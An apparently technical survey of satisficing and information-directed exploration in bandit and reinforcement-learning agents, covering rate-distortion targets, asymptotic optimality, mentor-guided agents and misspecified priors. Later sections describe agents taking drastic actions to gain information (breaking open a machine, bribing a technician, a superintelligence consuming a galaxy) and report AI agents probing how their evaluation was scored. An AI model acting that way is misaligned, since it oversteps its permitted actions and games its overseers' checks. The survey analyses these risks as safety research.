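Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, consider a row of K levers whose payoffs are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. There is no noise, so one pull reveals a lever's payoff exactly. With a million levers, identifying the best one takes 19.9 bits of information, and an agent that tries 1,000 levers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having found it. But one lever in ten has a payoff of at least 0.9, so the agent needs only ten pulls on average to find such a lever, even if K is infinite.

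Thompson sampling does badly here because some untried lever is almost certainly better than any the agent has tried. With infinitely many levers, it never pulls the same one twice, so its reward averages 0.5 per pull. At γ = 0.99 its discounted regret is 50, compared with 9.1 for an agent that keeps the first lever with a reward of at least 0.9.

Russo and Van Roy's satisficing target is the first lever, in a fixed order, that pays within ε of the best. Its entropy is finite even when K is infinite:

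H = −[ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)] / ε.

For ε = 0.1, this is 4.7 bits. If payoffs are noisy, the agent draws a payoff from its posterior for each lever it has tried. It then pulls the lever it tried earliest among those whose draws are good enough, or a new lever if none are.

In the noiseless problem, full Bayesian planning leads to the same kind of rule. The Gittins index of an untried lever is (1 − √(1 − γ))/γ, or 0.909 at γ = 0.99, so the optimal policy is to keep the first lever whose reward is at least that high. The ideal tolerance, 0.091, depends only on the discount factor. A tolerance of 0.01 would raise the regret to 25, because the agent would need 100 pulls on average to find a lever that qualified.

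Russo and Van Roy simulated an agent choosing among 250 levers over 500 rounds with a tolerance of 0.05. In the early rounds, its regret fell much faster than Thompson sampling's, with or without noise. They also simulated a website choosing among 400 advertisements. Each advertisement's value depended partly on two features it might share with others and partly on an effect of its own. Over the first 50 rounds, an agent that learned about the features and settled for a good-enough advertisement earned 1.21 per round. One that settled but ignored the features earned 0.79, and Thompson sampling, which used the features but never settled, earned 0.67.

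### The fewest bits for a given loss

The first good-enough lever is only one possible target. To find the least an agent could get away with learning, Russo and Van Roy borrow the rate-distortion function from Claude Shannon's theory of compression, where it gives the fewest bits a message needs if the receiver tolerates some error. Here it gives the fewest bits about the world that an agent needs in order to act within an average loss D of the optimum:

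R(D) = min I(Ã; θ), subject to E[R* − μ(Ã, θ)] ≤ D.

θ is the unknown world, R* is the best achievable reward and μ(Ã, θ) is the expected reward of the target action Ã. The mutual information I(Ã; θ) is the number of bits about the world needed to pick Ã. The minimum is over every way of choosing a target action given the world, including random ones.

For infinitely many levers, the budget shrinks quickly as the tolerance grows.

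| Average loss accepted | Bits to identify the first good-enough lever | Fewest bits possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | Infinite |
| 0.01 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| 0.05 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.10 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

When the tolerance is small, halving it adds about one bit to the information the agent needs. If the agent can tolerate a loss of 0.5, it needs no information, because picking a lever at random achieves that loss.

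The last column is lower because learning the first good-enough lever means identifying one particular lever, when many others would do. The target that requires the least information is a random choice among all the levers, weighted towards better ones. But an agent couldn't search by sampling from it, because the choice is spread over infinitely many levers. The chance of drawing one it has already tried is zero, so it would try a new lever every time. Russo and Van Roy point out that every bit is equally hard to send in a communication problem, while a learner may have to give up much more reward for some bits than for others.

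Their regret bound therefore includes the price of information as well as the amount:

regret ≤ D/(1 − γ) + √(Γ I(Ã; θ) / (1 − γ²)).

Γ is a discounted average of the information ratio, measured against the target instead of the best action. Information is in nats. The first term is the loss the agent accepts forever, and the second is the extra loss from learning the target. A tighter tolerance lowers the first term and usually raises the second. If some strategy keeps Γ below a fixed limit for every target, R(D) can replace I(Ã; θ).

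The bound is most useful when actions resemble one another. Suppose an agent chooses a direction in ten dimensions and its reward depends on how well the direction matches an unknown vector. If the vector's components are independent standard normal variables, the best direction earns about 3.1 on average. The agent needs at most 27 bits to come within 0.5 of that, however many directions are available. The bound is much looser for infinitely many noisy levers. With a tolerance of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the learning term is 144, although no agent can lose more than 100 in total.

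### Agents that compute their own target

A designer who picks a target by hand needs to know the problem well. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, have the agent compute a new target in every round, by minimising

I(Ã; world) + β E[(R* − reward of Ã)²].

The designer chooses only β, the weight on the squared shortfall. Each round has three steps:

1. The agent draws a set of possible worlds from its posterior.
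2. It finds the target with the lowest total, using the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard method from 1972 for computing rate-distortion functions. The result is a probability for each action in each possible world.
3. It picks one of the worlds at random and draws an action from the target's probabilities for that world.

Recomputing the target keeps the agent from searching forever, because once it has tried a lever, it can make that lever its target without learning anything more. With infinitely many noiseless levers, an agent that minimises the total exactly keeps the first lever it finds within 0.156 of the best when β = 100, and within 0.06 when β = 1,000.

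The method can also end exploration when rewards are noisy. In the earlier example, lever A pays half the time and lever B has a 0.2 chance of being better. With β = 50, the agent pulls B with probability 0.17 at first and 0.04 after one failure. Once B's failures outnumber its successes by two, the method's target becomes A, and the agent never pulls B again. If β is below 22, the agent never tries B. The Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.99 stops pulling B at the same point as the agent with β = 50, whereas information-directed sampling never stops.

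Arumugam and Van Roy prove that if β is fixed, an agent free to change its target can't always find something else to learn. Each observation is expected to lower the total by the information it provides about the current target, and switching targets can only lower it further. Since the total is never negative, the expected information the agent gains about all its successive targets is at most the initial total. For infinitely many levers with β = 100, that limit is 3.5 bits.

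They tested the method on levers with random payoffs, using up to 250 levers and ten runs per setting. With a very small β the agent acted almost at random, and with a very large one it behaved like Thompson sampling. With some values in between, it settled for a good lever sooner than it could have found the best one. With others, it found the best lever faster than Thompson sampling did, because a tolerance smaller than the gap between the two best levers makes learning easier without changing the final choice.

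In a further test with 50 levers, Arumugam and Van Roy let β rise as the information ratio fell. This clearly helped the agent find the best lever when rewards were 0 or 1, and helped slightly when they were normally distributed. But the limit on total information assumes a fixed β, and an agent that keeps raising β, and so its standards, can keep finding more to learn.

### Learning a simplified world

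An agent in a Markov decision process may need a model of its environment, but most of what the model could include may be irrelevant. In *Deciding What to Model*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2022) have the agent learn a simplified model. They build on value equivalence, the idea that two models are interchangeable if planning with either gives the same values, even if their predictions differ. Before each episode, the agent computes the simplification that needs the fewest bits while keeping the expected squared error in these values below the tolerance D. It then draws a possible model of the environment from its posterior, simplifies it and follows the best plan for the simplified model.

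Their example is an environment with N processes that all respond to the same action, where the nth contributes a reward of at most 1/n. They argue that an agent can ignore all but the first few. This isn't quite right, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit. With a million processes, the first 100 can contribute up to 5.2 per step and the rest up to 9.2. If the nth process's maximum reward were 1/n² instead, all the processes after the hundredth would together add less than 0.01 per step, and the agent could safely ignore them.

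For K episodes of H steps, one version of their regret bound is

√(Γ K R(D)) + 2K(H + 1)√D.

The second term can be large. With ten steps per episode, an average squared error of 0.0001 allows a loss of up to 0.22 per episode. The designer can also fix the number of bits the agent may acquire and get a matching bound for the best model of that size. Arumugam and Van Roy don't prove the limit on the information ratio that both bounds assume, and they leave open how to run the method on large problems.

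In *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Gummadi and colleagues (2024) describe an agent that keeps a distribution over the long-run value of each action, instead of planning with a model, and computes a good-enough action in every state it reaches. In one test, the agent started where three rivers met, and rivers with stronger currents had larger rewards at the far end. The agent could settle for an easier river when β was low, and it learned to swim the hardest when β was high enough. At one setting it learned the best route faster than an agent without a tolerance. These were small demonstrations, and the researchers say that β has to be tuned for each problem.

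### Counting only what existing data leave unknown

An agent often starts with recorded data. *Information-Directed Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, 2026) applies information-directed sampling to what remains uncertain after the agent has learned from that data. The information budget is then I(target; new experience | existing data). For example, if the data already include a good-enough lever, an agent looking for any such lever has nothing left to learn.

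Chen tests this on a problem with a common mode and a rare one. A default action gives a reward of 1 in both modes. A second action gives 0.2 in the common mode and 2 in the rare one. A probe gives 0.85 in the common mode and 1.85 in the rare one, so it reveals the mode but is never the best action. More existing data make the rare mode look less likely. The table shows average regret over 500 rounds.

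| Chance of the rare mode | Highest expected reward | Optimistic rule | Thompson sampling | Information-directed sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.7% | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.06 | 0.15 |
| 26.8% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.28 | 0.15 |
| 18.2% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.29 | 0.15 |
| 0.66% | 3.31 | 3.31 | 1.79 | 0.15 |

In the first three rows the probe also has the highest expected reward, so an agent that places no value on information does equally well. The last row is a better test. Only 0.06 bits of uncertainty remain, but resolving them is worth about 3.3 in reward.

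The agent would have probed even if the probe hadn't been worthwhile, however unlikely the rare mode was and however few rounds remained. It can't randomize between actions here, and the default has an infinite information ratio because it has some expected regret and reveals nothing. With 500 rounds, for example, a probe that lowers reward by 0.15 isn't worthwhile if the chance of the rare mode is below about 0.03%.

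In a second test, the existing data came from a biased source. With 20 records, a version of the rule that penalises uninformative actions less heavily had a regret of 3.6, compared with 4.8 for the optimistic rule and 10.6 for Thompson sampling. With 100 records, this version did worse than both. Chen also adapted the rule to six simulated robot-movement tasks, where it had the highest total score, with 648.9 compared to the runner-up's 633.2. One task accounts for the whole lead, and each result averages only three runs.

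### What a tolerance limits

A tolerance can limit how much information an agent needs even when there is always more worth knowing. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, describe an "insatiable" bandit with infinitely many switches, of which the agent can turn on any finite number at once. About 16% of the switches increase the reward and the rest reduce it, so the agent can always earn more by finding more good ones. If it considers only the first 100 switches, it needs at most 100 bits to decide which of them to turn on, and it can earn at most 8.3 per round on average. The limit on information disappears if the agent keeps considering more switches.

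Someone has to choose the tolerance, and the theory gives limited help. In one set of simulations, Russo and Van Roy set it to 3/√T for T rounds, and they describe the choice of 3 as somewhat ad hoc. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, a 2026 paper on agents that look for a lever above a fixed satisfaction level, notes that the choice of level strongly affects learning and performance. A fixed level can also be out of reach. If a designer sets the level at 0.95 and no lever ever gives more than 0.9, an agent that tries a new lever whenever the old ones fall short will search forever. A tolerance measured from the best achievable reward avoids this, but the agent then has to know or estimate that reward.

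The tolerance in R(D) is also a limit on average loss, so a tolerance of 0.1 allows a 1% chance of losing 10, which may be unacceptable if the loss is a broken robot. Squaring the shortfall, as Arumugam and Van Roy do, makes large losses count for more but doesn't rule them out.

A tolerance also doesn't restrict how the agent gets its information. To find a lever within 0.1 of the best, it could make about ten pulls or spend one round reading the owner's confidential list of payoffs. Reading the list loses less reward, so a Bayes-optimal agent would prefer it unless the reward included a penalty for reading it. Satisficing Thompson sampling wouldn't read the list, because it takes only actions that might themselves be good enough. This is due to the sampling rule, which would also stop the agent from reading a public list.

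## Whether the demand for information stays bounded when goals are long or broad

An agent that values information only for its task never gives up more reward to get information than it expects to gain by using it. How much it can gain depends on how long the rewards continue and how many decisions they involve, and neither has a natural limit.

### Longer horizons

If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and T steps remain, the return lies between 0 and T, so no observation can be worth more than T. With a discount factor γ, the limit is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99 and a million for γ = 0.999999. The value of information can come close to this limit. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 each time the agent enters the right code and 0 otherwise. With a billion possible codes and 1,000 steps left, the agent's expected return is almost 0 without the code and 1,000 with it.

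A long horizon also makes unlikely discoveries worth pursuing. Suppose an inquiry reduces reward by 1 unit and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing an option that is better by 0.25 per step. The expected gain is 0.00025 for each remaining step, so the inquiry is worthwhile once more than 4,000 steps remain. With a million steps left, the expected gain is 250 units, and the inquiry would break even with only a 1 in 250,000 chance of success.

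An agent's actual exploration can grow much more slowly than this ceiling. The table covers a Bayes-optimal agent in two earlier problems. In one, lever A pays half the time and lever B has a 0.2 chance of being better. In the other, there are infinitely many levers, each with a fixed payoff that is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

| Discount factor | Value of perfect information about B | Lead of failures at which the agent quits B | Average pulls of B if it is bad | Average number of levers tried, out of infinitely many |
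|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| 0.9999 | 500 | 7 | 14 | 101 |
| 0.999999 | 50,000 | 11 | 22 | 1,001 |

From the top row to the bottom, the horizon and the value of perfect information both grow 10,000-fold. But the number of pulls the agent wastes on a bad B grows only from 4 to 22, because each extra failure cuts the odds that B is good to a third of what they were. With infinitely many levers, the length of the search grows with the square root of the horizon. In both problems, exploration takes up a smaller share of the agent's time as the horizon grows.

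These searches stay short because an agent can learn about a lever by pulling it, which sacrifices little reward. If the only way to learn about B required sacrificing much more, the most patient agent in the table would give up as much as 50,000 units of reward for 0.72 bits of information.

### Broader goals

A goal is broad if the reward depends on many different decisions. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 machines, each with its own levers A and B, and each B lever is good or bad independently of the others. The best policy specifies a lever for every machine, so its entropy is 722 bits instead of 0.72. If the agent collects the winnings from all the machines, perfect information is worth 50 per round instead of 0.05.

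If the designer instead rewards the average winnings, the limit on what the agent will give up for information stays the same. The agent still has 722 bits to learn, but each is worth a thousandth as much, and many may no longer be worth a pull. A broader goal therefore always makes more facts relevant, but it makes the agent willing to give up more in total only if the rewards are summed.

A fact that matters to several parts of a task is more valuable when the rewards from those parts add up. If the inquiry with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success could reveal an option that is better by 0.25 on all 1,000 machines, it would be worthwhile whenever more than four steps remained. For facts like this, broadening the task increases the value of inquiry, as lengthening the horizon does.

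Some research measures how much an agent must know to handle many long goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can pursue any goal made up of as many as n sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a robot might have to carry out a series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who could observe the agent's choices between suitable pairs of goals could work out the probability P of any transition in its environment with an error of at most

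√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The agent's choices reveal transition probabilities because a competent agent picks the alternative more likely to succeed. With δ = 0.1 and a transition that happens half the time, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.075 for goals with 101 sub-goals and 0.0075 for goals with 10,001. Estimating the probability of rare transitions requires much longer goals. For a transition with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the error bound falls below that probability only when goals have more than about 2,200 sub-goals, so an agent with shorter goals may not need to know that the transition is possible.

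The proof assumes a finite environment that the agent observes fully, with fixed probabilities and no state from which it can't return. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, and shows that less general agents also contain a model. Both papers are about what a capable agent must know, some of which a designer could supply. But an agent that has to discover it has more to learn as its goals get longer and more varied.

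### The cheesecake galaxy

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an extreme case of exploration that ends, in which a superintelligence controls a billion galaxies and wants to eat as much cheesecake as possible, weighted by how tasty it is. It can't calculate the best recipe in advance, so it has to try the plausible ones. It might spend its first million years using up one galaxy on experiments, never making the same cheesecake twice, until the expected improvement from another recipe was infinitesimal. It would then turn the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and never experiment again. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that the example is simplified and that they don't expect a real AI to want cheesecake.

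One galaxy is a billionth of the agent's resources, so the experiments are worthwhile if they improve the rest of the cheesecake by more than about one part in a billion. Even a smaller improvement would be enough, because the agent also eats the experiments.

This drive is strictly satiable, and exploration is a tiny share of what the agent does, but anyone living in the galaxy it used would lose everything. A proof that exploration ends does not show how much the agent will use up first. Even a small fraction of the agent's resources can be enormous compared with what everyone else has.

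The example also depends on diminishing returns. If there were always a noticeably better recipe to find, as in the bandit with infinitely many useful switches, the agent might never have a reason to stop exploring.

### Agents that must try everything

Agents with a stronger guarantee, called asymptotic optimality, never stop exploring. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected return approaches, over time, the best return available from its current position. In the strong version, this happens with probability 1 in every environment a computer could simulate. The weak version only requires the shortfall, averaged over time, to approach zero.

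Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that such an agent has to try everything. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only ten times, although it keeps getting the opportunity to try it again.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one, except that the eleventh try leads to the maximum reward forever.
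3. The agent never makes the eleventh try, so its experience is the same in both environments, and so is its behaviour.
4. In the second environment, it therefore keeps passing up the maximum reward, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there.

The same argument works for any number of tries, so the agent must repeat every computable course of action infinitely often if it keeps getting the opportunity.

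Take any event that the agent could bring about, such as its own destruction. Suppose the agent keeps reaching recognisable situations in which some fixed course of action would cause the event with a probability of at least 1%. Each try leaves at most a 99% chance of avoiding the event, so the chance of avoiding it through 1,000 tries is at most about 0.004%, and it goes to zero as the tries continue. So, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent stops reaching such situations. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer bring about its own destruction, because in the real world this would usually mean that it had lost most of its abilities.

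The theorem has three main assumptions. The guarantee must cover every computable environment, including ones in which mistakes are permanent. The agent must discount the future so that its total return is finite. And the real environment must contain no "heaven", a situation in which the agent can stay close to the maximum reward forever. If there were one, the agent might discover it and safely stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time try everything even if there is a heaven.

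The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current position. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that an agent in a permanent trap counts as successful, since nothing it does there makes any difference. In their example of the underlying problem, an agent must choose between two untried actions, where one leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without further information, no learner can guarantee a good result.

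An agent can follow the rule of trying everything while exploring less and less often. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called Inq, which is more likely to explore when it expects to gain more information about its environment. The total information it can expect to gain is finite, so its probability of exploring goes to zero. But it still explores infinitely often, as would an agent that explored with probability 1/t at step t, or the information-directed agent that keeps returning to lever B. In an environment with traps, these occasional experiments can be fatal.

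### Why Bayes-optimal agents can stop

A Bayes-optimal agent has no such guarantee, so it doesn't have to try everything. It tries something only if, given its beliefs, it expects to gain more than it loses. One of the researchers behind the theorem wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, although he realised he might be missing out on something enormous.

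Cohen and colleagues also give a numerical example. A safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. A second action gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action never giving a reward, and spreads the rest over possible starting steps, with 1/4 on step 0. Its discount factor is 0.9. Trying the second action once at the start gives a discount-weighted average reward of at least 0.5875 per step, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore.

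If the action fails at step t, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to 1/(t + 3). After a failure at step 100, this probability is 1/103, and another test would lower the average value to at most 0.455. The agent therefore never tests the action again. If the action starts giving rewards at step 1,000, the agent will keep getting half the reward it could.

The example also shows how patience delays satiation. Even on the most favourable assumptions, another test is worthwhile only if

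1/(t + 3) > (1 − γ)/(2 − γ).

No further test can be worthwhile after a failure at step 8 or later with γ = 0.9, or at step 998 or later with γ = 0.999. The agent always stops testing eventually, but the last step at which it might still test is roughly proportional to its horizon.

The agents in Orseau's theorem, which consider every computable environment, can stop exploring in the same way. The best known is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding exploration such as Thompson sampling alleviates the problem. But a Thompson-sampling agent is asymptotically optimal in the weak sense, so Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to it. In a world with traps, the exploration that helps the agent find good options therefore also exposes it to every accessible disaster.

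Stopping early does not guarantee safety either. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, point out that whether AIXI avoids traps or heads into them depends on its prior. A Bayes-optimal agent will carry out a fatal experiment if it considers the experiment promising.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor choose its exploratory actions. Otherwise, Mentee takes the actions with the highest expected return under its current beliefs. The mentor can be a person or another AI system and doesn't have to be good at the task.

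Mentee is more likely to hand control to its mentor when it expects to gain more information about the environment and the mentor's behaviour. It considers mentoring periods of every length, because some facts can be learned only after many steps. The information budget again ensures that the probability of asking for help goes to zero. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as its mentor and may do better.

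Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a grid of 100 squares. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor. It also collected more than Inq and two other asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked for help on 6.7% of steps.

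This was an easy test for Mentee, because its mentor already knew the most important facts about the grid and the other agents had no such help. Mentee is also safe only while the mentor is in control. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that if Mentee's own beliefs generalise badly, it could still end up in disaster when it acts on them.

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent deals with this by also handing control to a mentor when it expects things to go badly. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent could lose far more than it could gain by trying something new. If its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. A mentor also takes over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from the mentors' strategies.

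They prove that if L is large enough, the agent's own plan will never cause an event that a short enough program can recognise unless a mentor has already caused it. Each extra bit of program length doubles the L required, and their bound on how often a mentor has to step in for safety rises in proportion to L. The agent treats beneficial novelty the same as dangerous novelty, so it can't achieve a simply described success that is beyond its mentors. The agent also isn't computable.

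The random handovers to mentors become rarer only slowly. At step t, the agent starts one with probability t^(−1/3), and it lasts (ln t)/(6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, the mentors are still in control about 70% of the time after a million steps, and about 4% after a trillion.

Plaut and colleagues have their agent ask a mentor for help when its situation isn't similar to any it has seen before. They assume that what it learns in one state carries over to similar states. Under this and some standard assumptions, both the number of requests and the reward lost compared with the mentor grow more slowly than the number of steps T, even when mistakes are permanent. The guarantee is weak when similarity depends on many dimensions. With n dimensions, the bound on lost reward grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For ten dimensions and a million steps, that is about 530,000, ignoring constant factors.

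### How much an agent learns and how it learns it

The value of information determines both how much information an agent seeks and how it gets it, but mentor-guided designs separate the two. Mentee seeks information about its whole environment, far more than its task requires, but a mentor chooses how to get it. A task-driven agent seeks much less, but it chooses the method itself and compares methods only by their effect on its expected return.

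A small demand for information can therefore lead to drastic action. At γ = 0.999999, if the agent had no other way to find out about lever B, it would break open the machine to resolve 0.72 bits of uncertainty, even if that meant losing 1,000 units of reward.

The most useful information may also be about how the reward works rather than the task its designers intended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that AI agents in a security incident seemed mainly motivated by learning how their evaluation was scored, not by stealing answer keys.

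### Narrow tasks, short horizons and priced side effects

One reply is that designers don't have to give agents long-term or broad goals. An agent with a narrow task, a short horizon and a penalty for side effects should need little information and have little reason to take drastic action to get it.

A narrow task reduces the number of relevant facts, but not necessarily the value of each. Running one machine instead of 1,000 reduces the entropy of the best policy from 722 bits to 0.72, but the remaining fact is still worth 0.05 per later pull. An agent that expects to pull levers for a million steps will give up a lot of reward to learn that fact. A narrow task therefore keeps the demand for information bounded only if there is also a limit on how long the rewards continue.

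Short horizons directly lower the limit on how much information can be worth. In an episode of 100 steps with rewards of at most 1, no information can be worth more than 100, and the inquiry that needs 4,000 steps to be worthwhile is worth only about 0.025. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at goals that depend only on the very next state without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities, so such an agent needs no model of the world to pick its actions.

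*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) bases an agent's design on a short horizon. The agent cares only about reward in the current episode, during which it exchanges text with a human operator in a sealed room. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent gets no reward for the remaining steps. Its actions can't affect the outside world until its rewards for the episode are settled, so it has no reason to seek power or information there.

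A short horizon is not enough to make this design work. The room must really be sealed, and the agent must learn that outside events can't affect its reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter need a further assumption to prove that it learns this. The agent also has no incentive to learn things that would help only in later episodes, so they have a human mentor take over for whole episodes, with a probability that is proportional to the expected information gain and fades to zero. Information gain is therefore again a reason to explore, because the agent itself values information over too short a horizon.

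This short-sightedness can forfeit large gains. Suppose a million steps of work are divided into 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. The inquiry that uses up 1 unit of value would return 250 over the whole period, but only about 0.25 within any one episode, so the agent never makes it. The designer gets a small bound on information-seeking but loses an expected gain of 249. Training an agent on a short-horizon objective also doesn't guarantee that it will explore less. When Rentschler and Roberts removed credit for later episodes, their language model did about as well on the bandit task as before.

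A penalty on side effects deters the agent as long as it is higher than the value of the information. If breaking open the machine has a penalty of 10 and perfect information is worth 0.05 per later pull, the agent leaves the machine alone unless more than 200 pulls remain. With a penalty of 1,000, it leaves the machine alone unless more than 20,000 remain. No fixed penalty is always enough for an agent with an unlimited horizon.

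Combining a penalty with a short horizon is more effective. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no information is worth more than 100, so an immediate and certain penalty of more than 100 rules out an action whatever the agent might learn from it. The designer only has to put an upper limit on what any fact could be worth, without predicting which facts the agent will want.

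The designer has to predict which actions to penalize. If a penalty deters the agent from breaking open the machine, it may bribe the technician instead, unless the reward penalizes that too. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent doesn't need a list of penalized actions because it treats everything new as potentially terrible, but it also gives up beneficial discoveries.

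## Wrong priors and wrong models

An agent calculates the value of information from its own prior. If the prior is wrong, the agent may stop exploring before it has learned what it needs, or keep looking for an answer it will never find.

A prior can give the true world too little probability, or leave it out by giving it none. Evidence can raise a small probability but not a probability of zero. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) calls an agent's set of models misspecified only if it leaves out the true world.

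In the lever example, A pays half the time and B pays on either 3/4 or 1/4 of pulls. With γ = 0.99, an agent that starts with a 1 in 37 chance that B is good (pays on 3/4 of pulls) never tries it, even if B really is good. It therefore never sees the four successes in a row that would raise the probability to 69%. A more patient agent, with γ = 0.9999, would recover from the same prior because it tries B, and it abandons a good B only 0.4% of the time.

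Suppose instead that the agent believes B pays on either 90% or 45% of pulls, when it actually pays on 60% and is better than A. Six successes in ten pulls, the average result, cut the odds of 90% against 45% by a factor of 14. The more often the agent pulls B, the more certain it becomes that B pays on 45% of pulls and that A is better.

Esponda and colleagues show that, in general, an agent's beliefs come to concentrate on the models that best predict the data, given how often the agent has taken each action. Since different actions produce different data, the agent's choices can determine which wrong model looks best.

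### A prior that forbids exploration

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a prior that makes AIXI obey an arbitrary rule out of fear. They call it the dogmatic prior, and it works as follows:

1. Pick any policy a computer could carry out, such as always pressing the left of two buttons, and a small number ε.
2. Define an environment called hell. As long as the agent follows the policy, hell produces the same observations and rewards, with the same probabilities, as the agent's ordinary prior predicts. After the first deviation, it gives a reward of 0 forever.
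3. Give hell a probability of 1/(1 + ε) and the ordinary prior the remaining ε/(1 + ε).

With ε = 0.01, hell has a probability of 99%. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, pressing the right button can be worth at most 0.0099 per step on average. So pressing left is the only optimal action whenever the agent expects it to give more than 0.01, even if pressing right would really give 1 every time.

The agent never collects evidence against hell because it would have to stop pressing left to get it. While it presses left, hell and the ordinary prior make the same predictions, so Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged. Any reward after a single press of the right button would refute hell. But the agent expects that press to forfeit all its later rewards, so patience doesn't help here, although it did with lever B. The agent will press right only if it expects almost no reward from continuing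 to press left.

This prior gives some probability to every computable environment, including the true one, but such a prior can still prevent learning. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, some prior of this kind makes AIXI's return arbitrarily close to that policy's return, whatever the environment.

Leike and Hutter also describe an "indifference prior" for agents with a fixed deadline. With two buttons, it works as if a hidden coin toss at each step decided which button took effect. The agent then expects the same observations whatever it does, so every policy is optimal and no experiment has any value. They call this prior unnatural, partly because it has to change with the deadline.

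### How the loss grows with the error

Most priors are only somewhat wrong. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, measure the error by the total-variation distance d, the largest difference between the probabilities that two priors give to any event. Over H rounds, Thompson sampling with the wrong prior earns less than Thompson sampling with the right one by at most

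2H²dB,

where B is the largest possible gap between the best and worst actions' average rewards.

The horizon H appears twice because it affects both the chance that the agent's history changes and the amount it can then lose. The wrong prior changes each choice with an average probability of at most 2d, so the chance that it changes the history within H rounds is at most 2dH. A changed history can lose up to BH. With B = 1 and d = 0.001, the limit on the expected loss is 0.2 over ten rounds and 20 over a hundred. At 500 rounds it equals the most that any agent could lose, so it no longer rules anything out. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that the loss does grow with H²d for some pairs of priors.

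Full Bayesian planning is less sensitive to a wrong prior. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, any policy's expected returns under the two priors differ by at most dH. When the right prior is used to evaluate both, the policy that is best under the wrong prior is therefore at most 2dH worse than the best policy. For d = 0.001 and H = 100 rounds, the bound is 0.2 instead of 20. The dogmatic prior can still cause large losses because its distance from the ordinary prior is about 0.99.

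Simchowitz and colleagues extend their bound to any rule whose action probabilities change by at most n times as much as its posterior does. The bound is then n times larger. One such rule is a version of the knowledge gradient that estimates the value of information from random samples.

They tested it on 20 levers with 16 possible patterns of reward and ten pulls per task. Four of the levers never give much reward, but pulling them quickly reveals the pattern. Under the true prior, four of the patterns have a combined probability of 90%. The wrong prior makes all 16 equally likely and is at a distance of 0.65 from the true one.

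Thompson sampling never pulled the revealing levers under either prior, because those levers are never the best. With the right prior, the knowledge gradient almost always began with the most useful revealing lever, and it earned far more than any version of Thompson sampling. With the wrong prior, it still began with revealing levers but divided its first pulls evenly among all four. The theory can't explain this robustness, because n is 4,600 for the experiment's settings, which makes the bound informative only for distances below about 1 in 92,000.

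In *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, Liu and Li (2015) measure the quality of a prior by the probability p it gives to the true world. For two actions and two possible worlds, they prove that worst-case regret over T rounds grows as √(T/p) when p is small and as √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1. Cutting p from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore multiplies the worst-case regret by ten.

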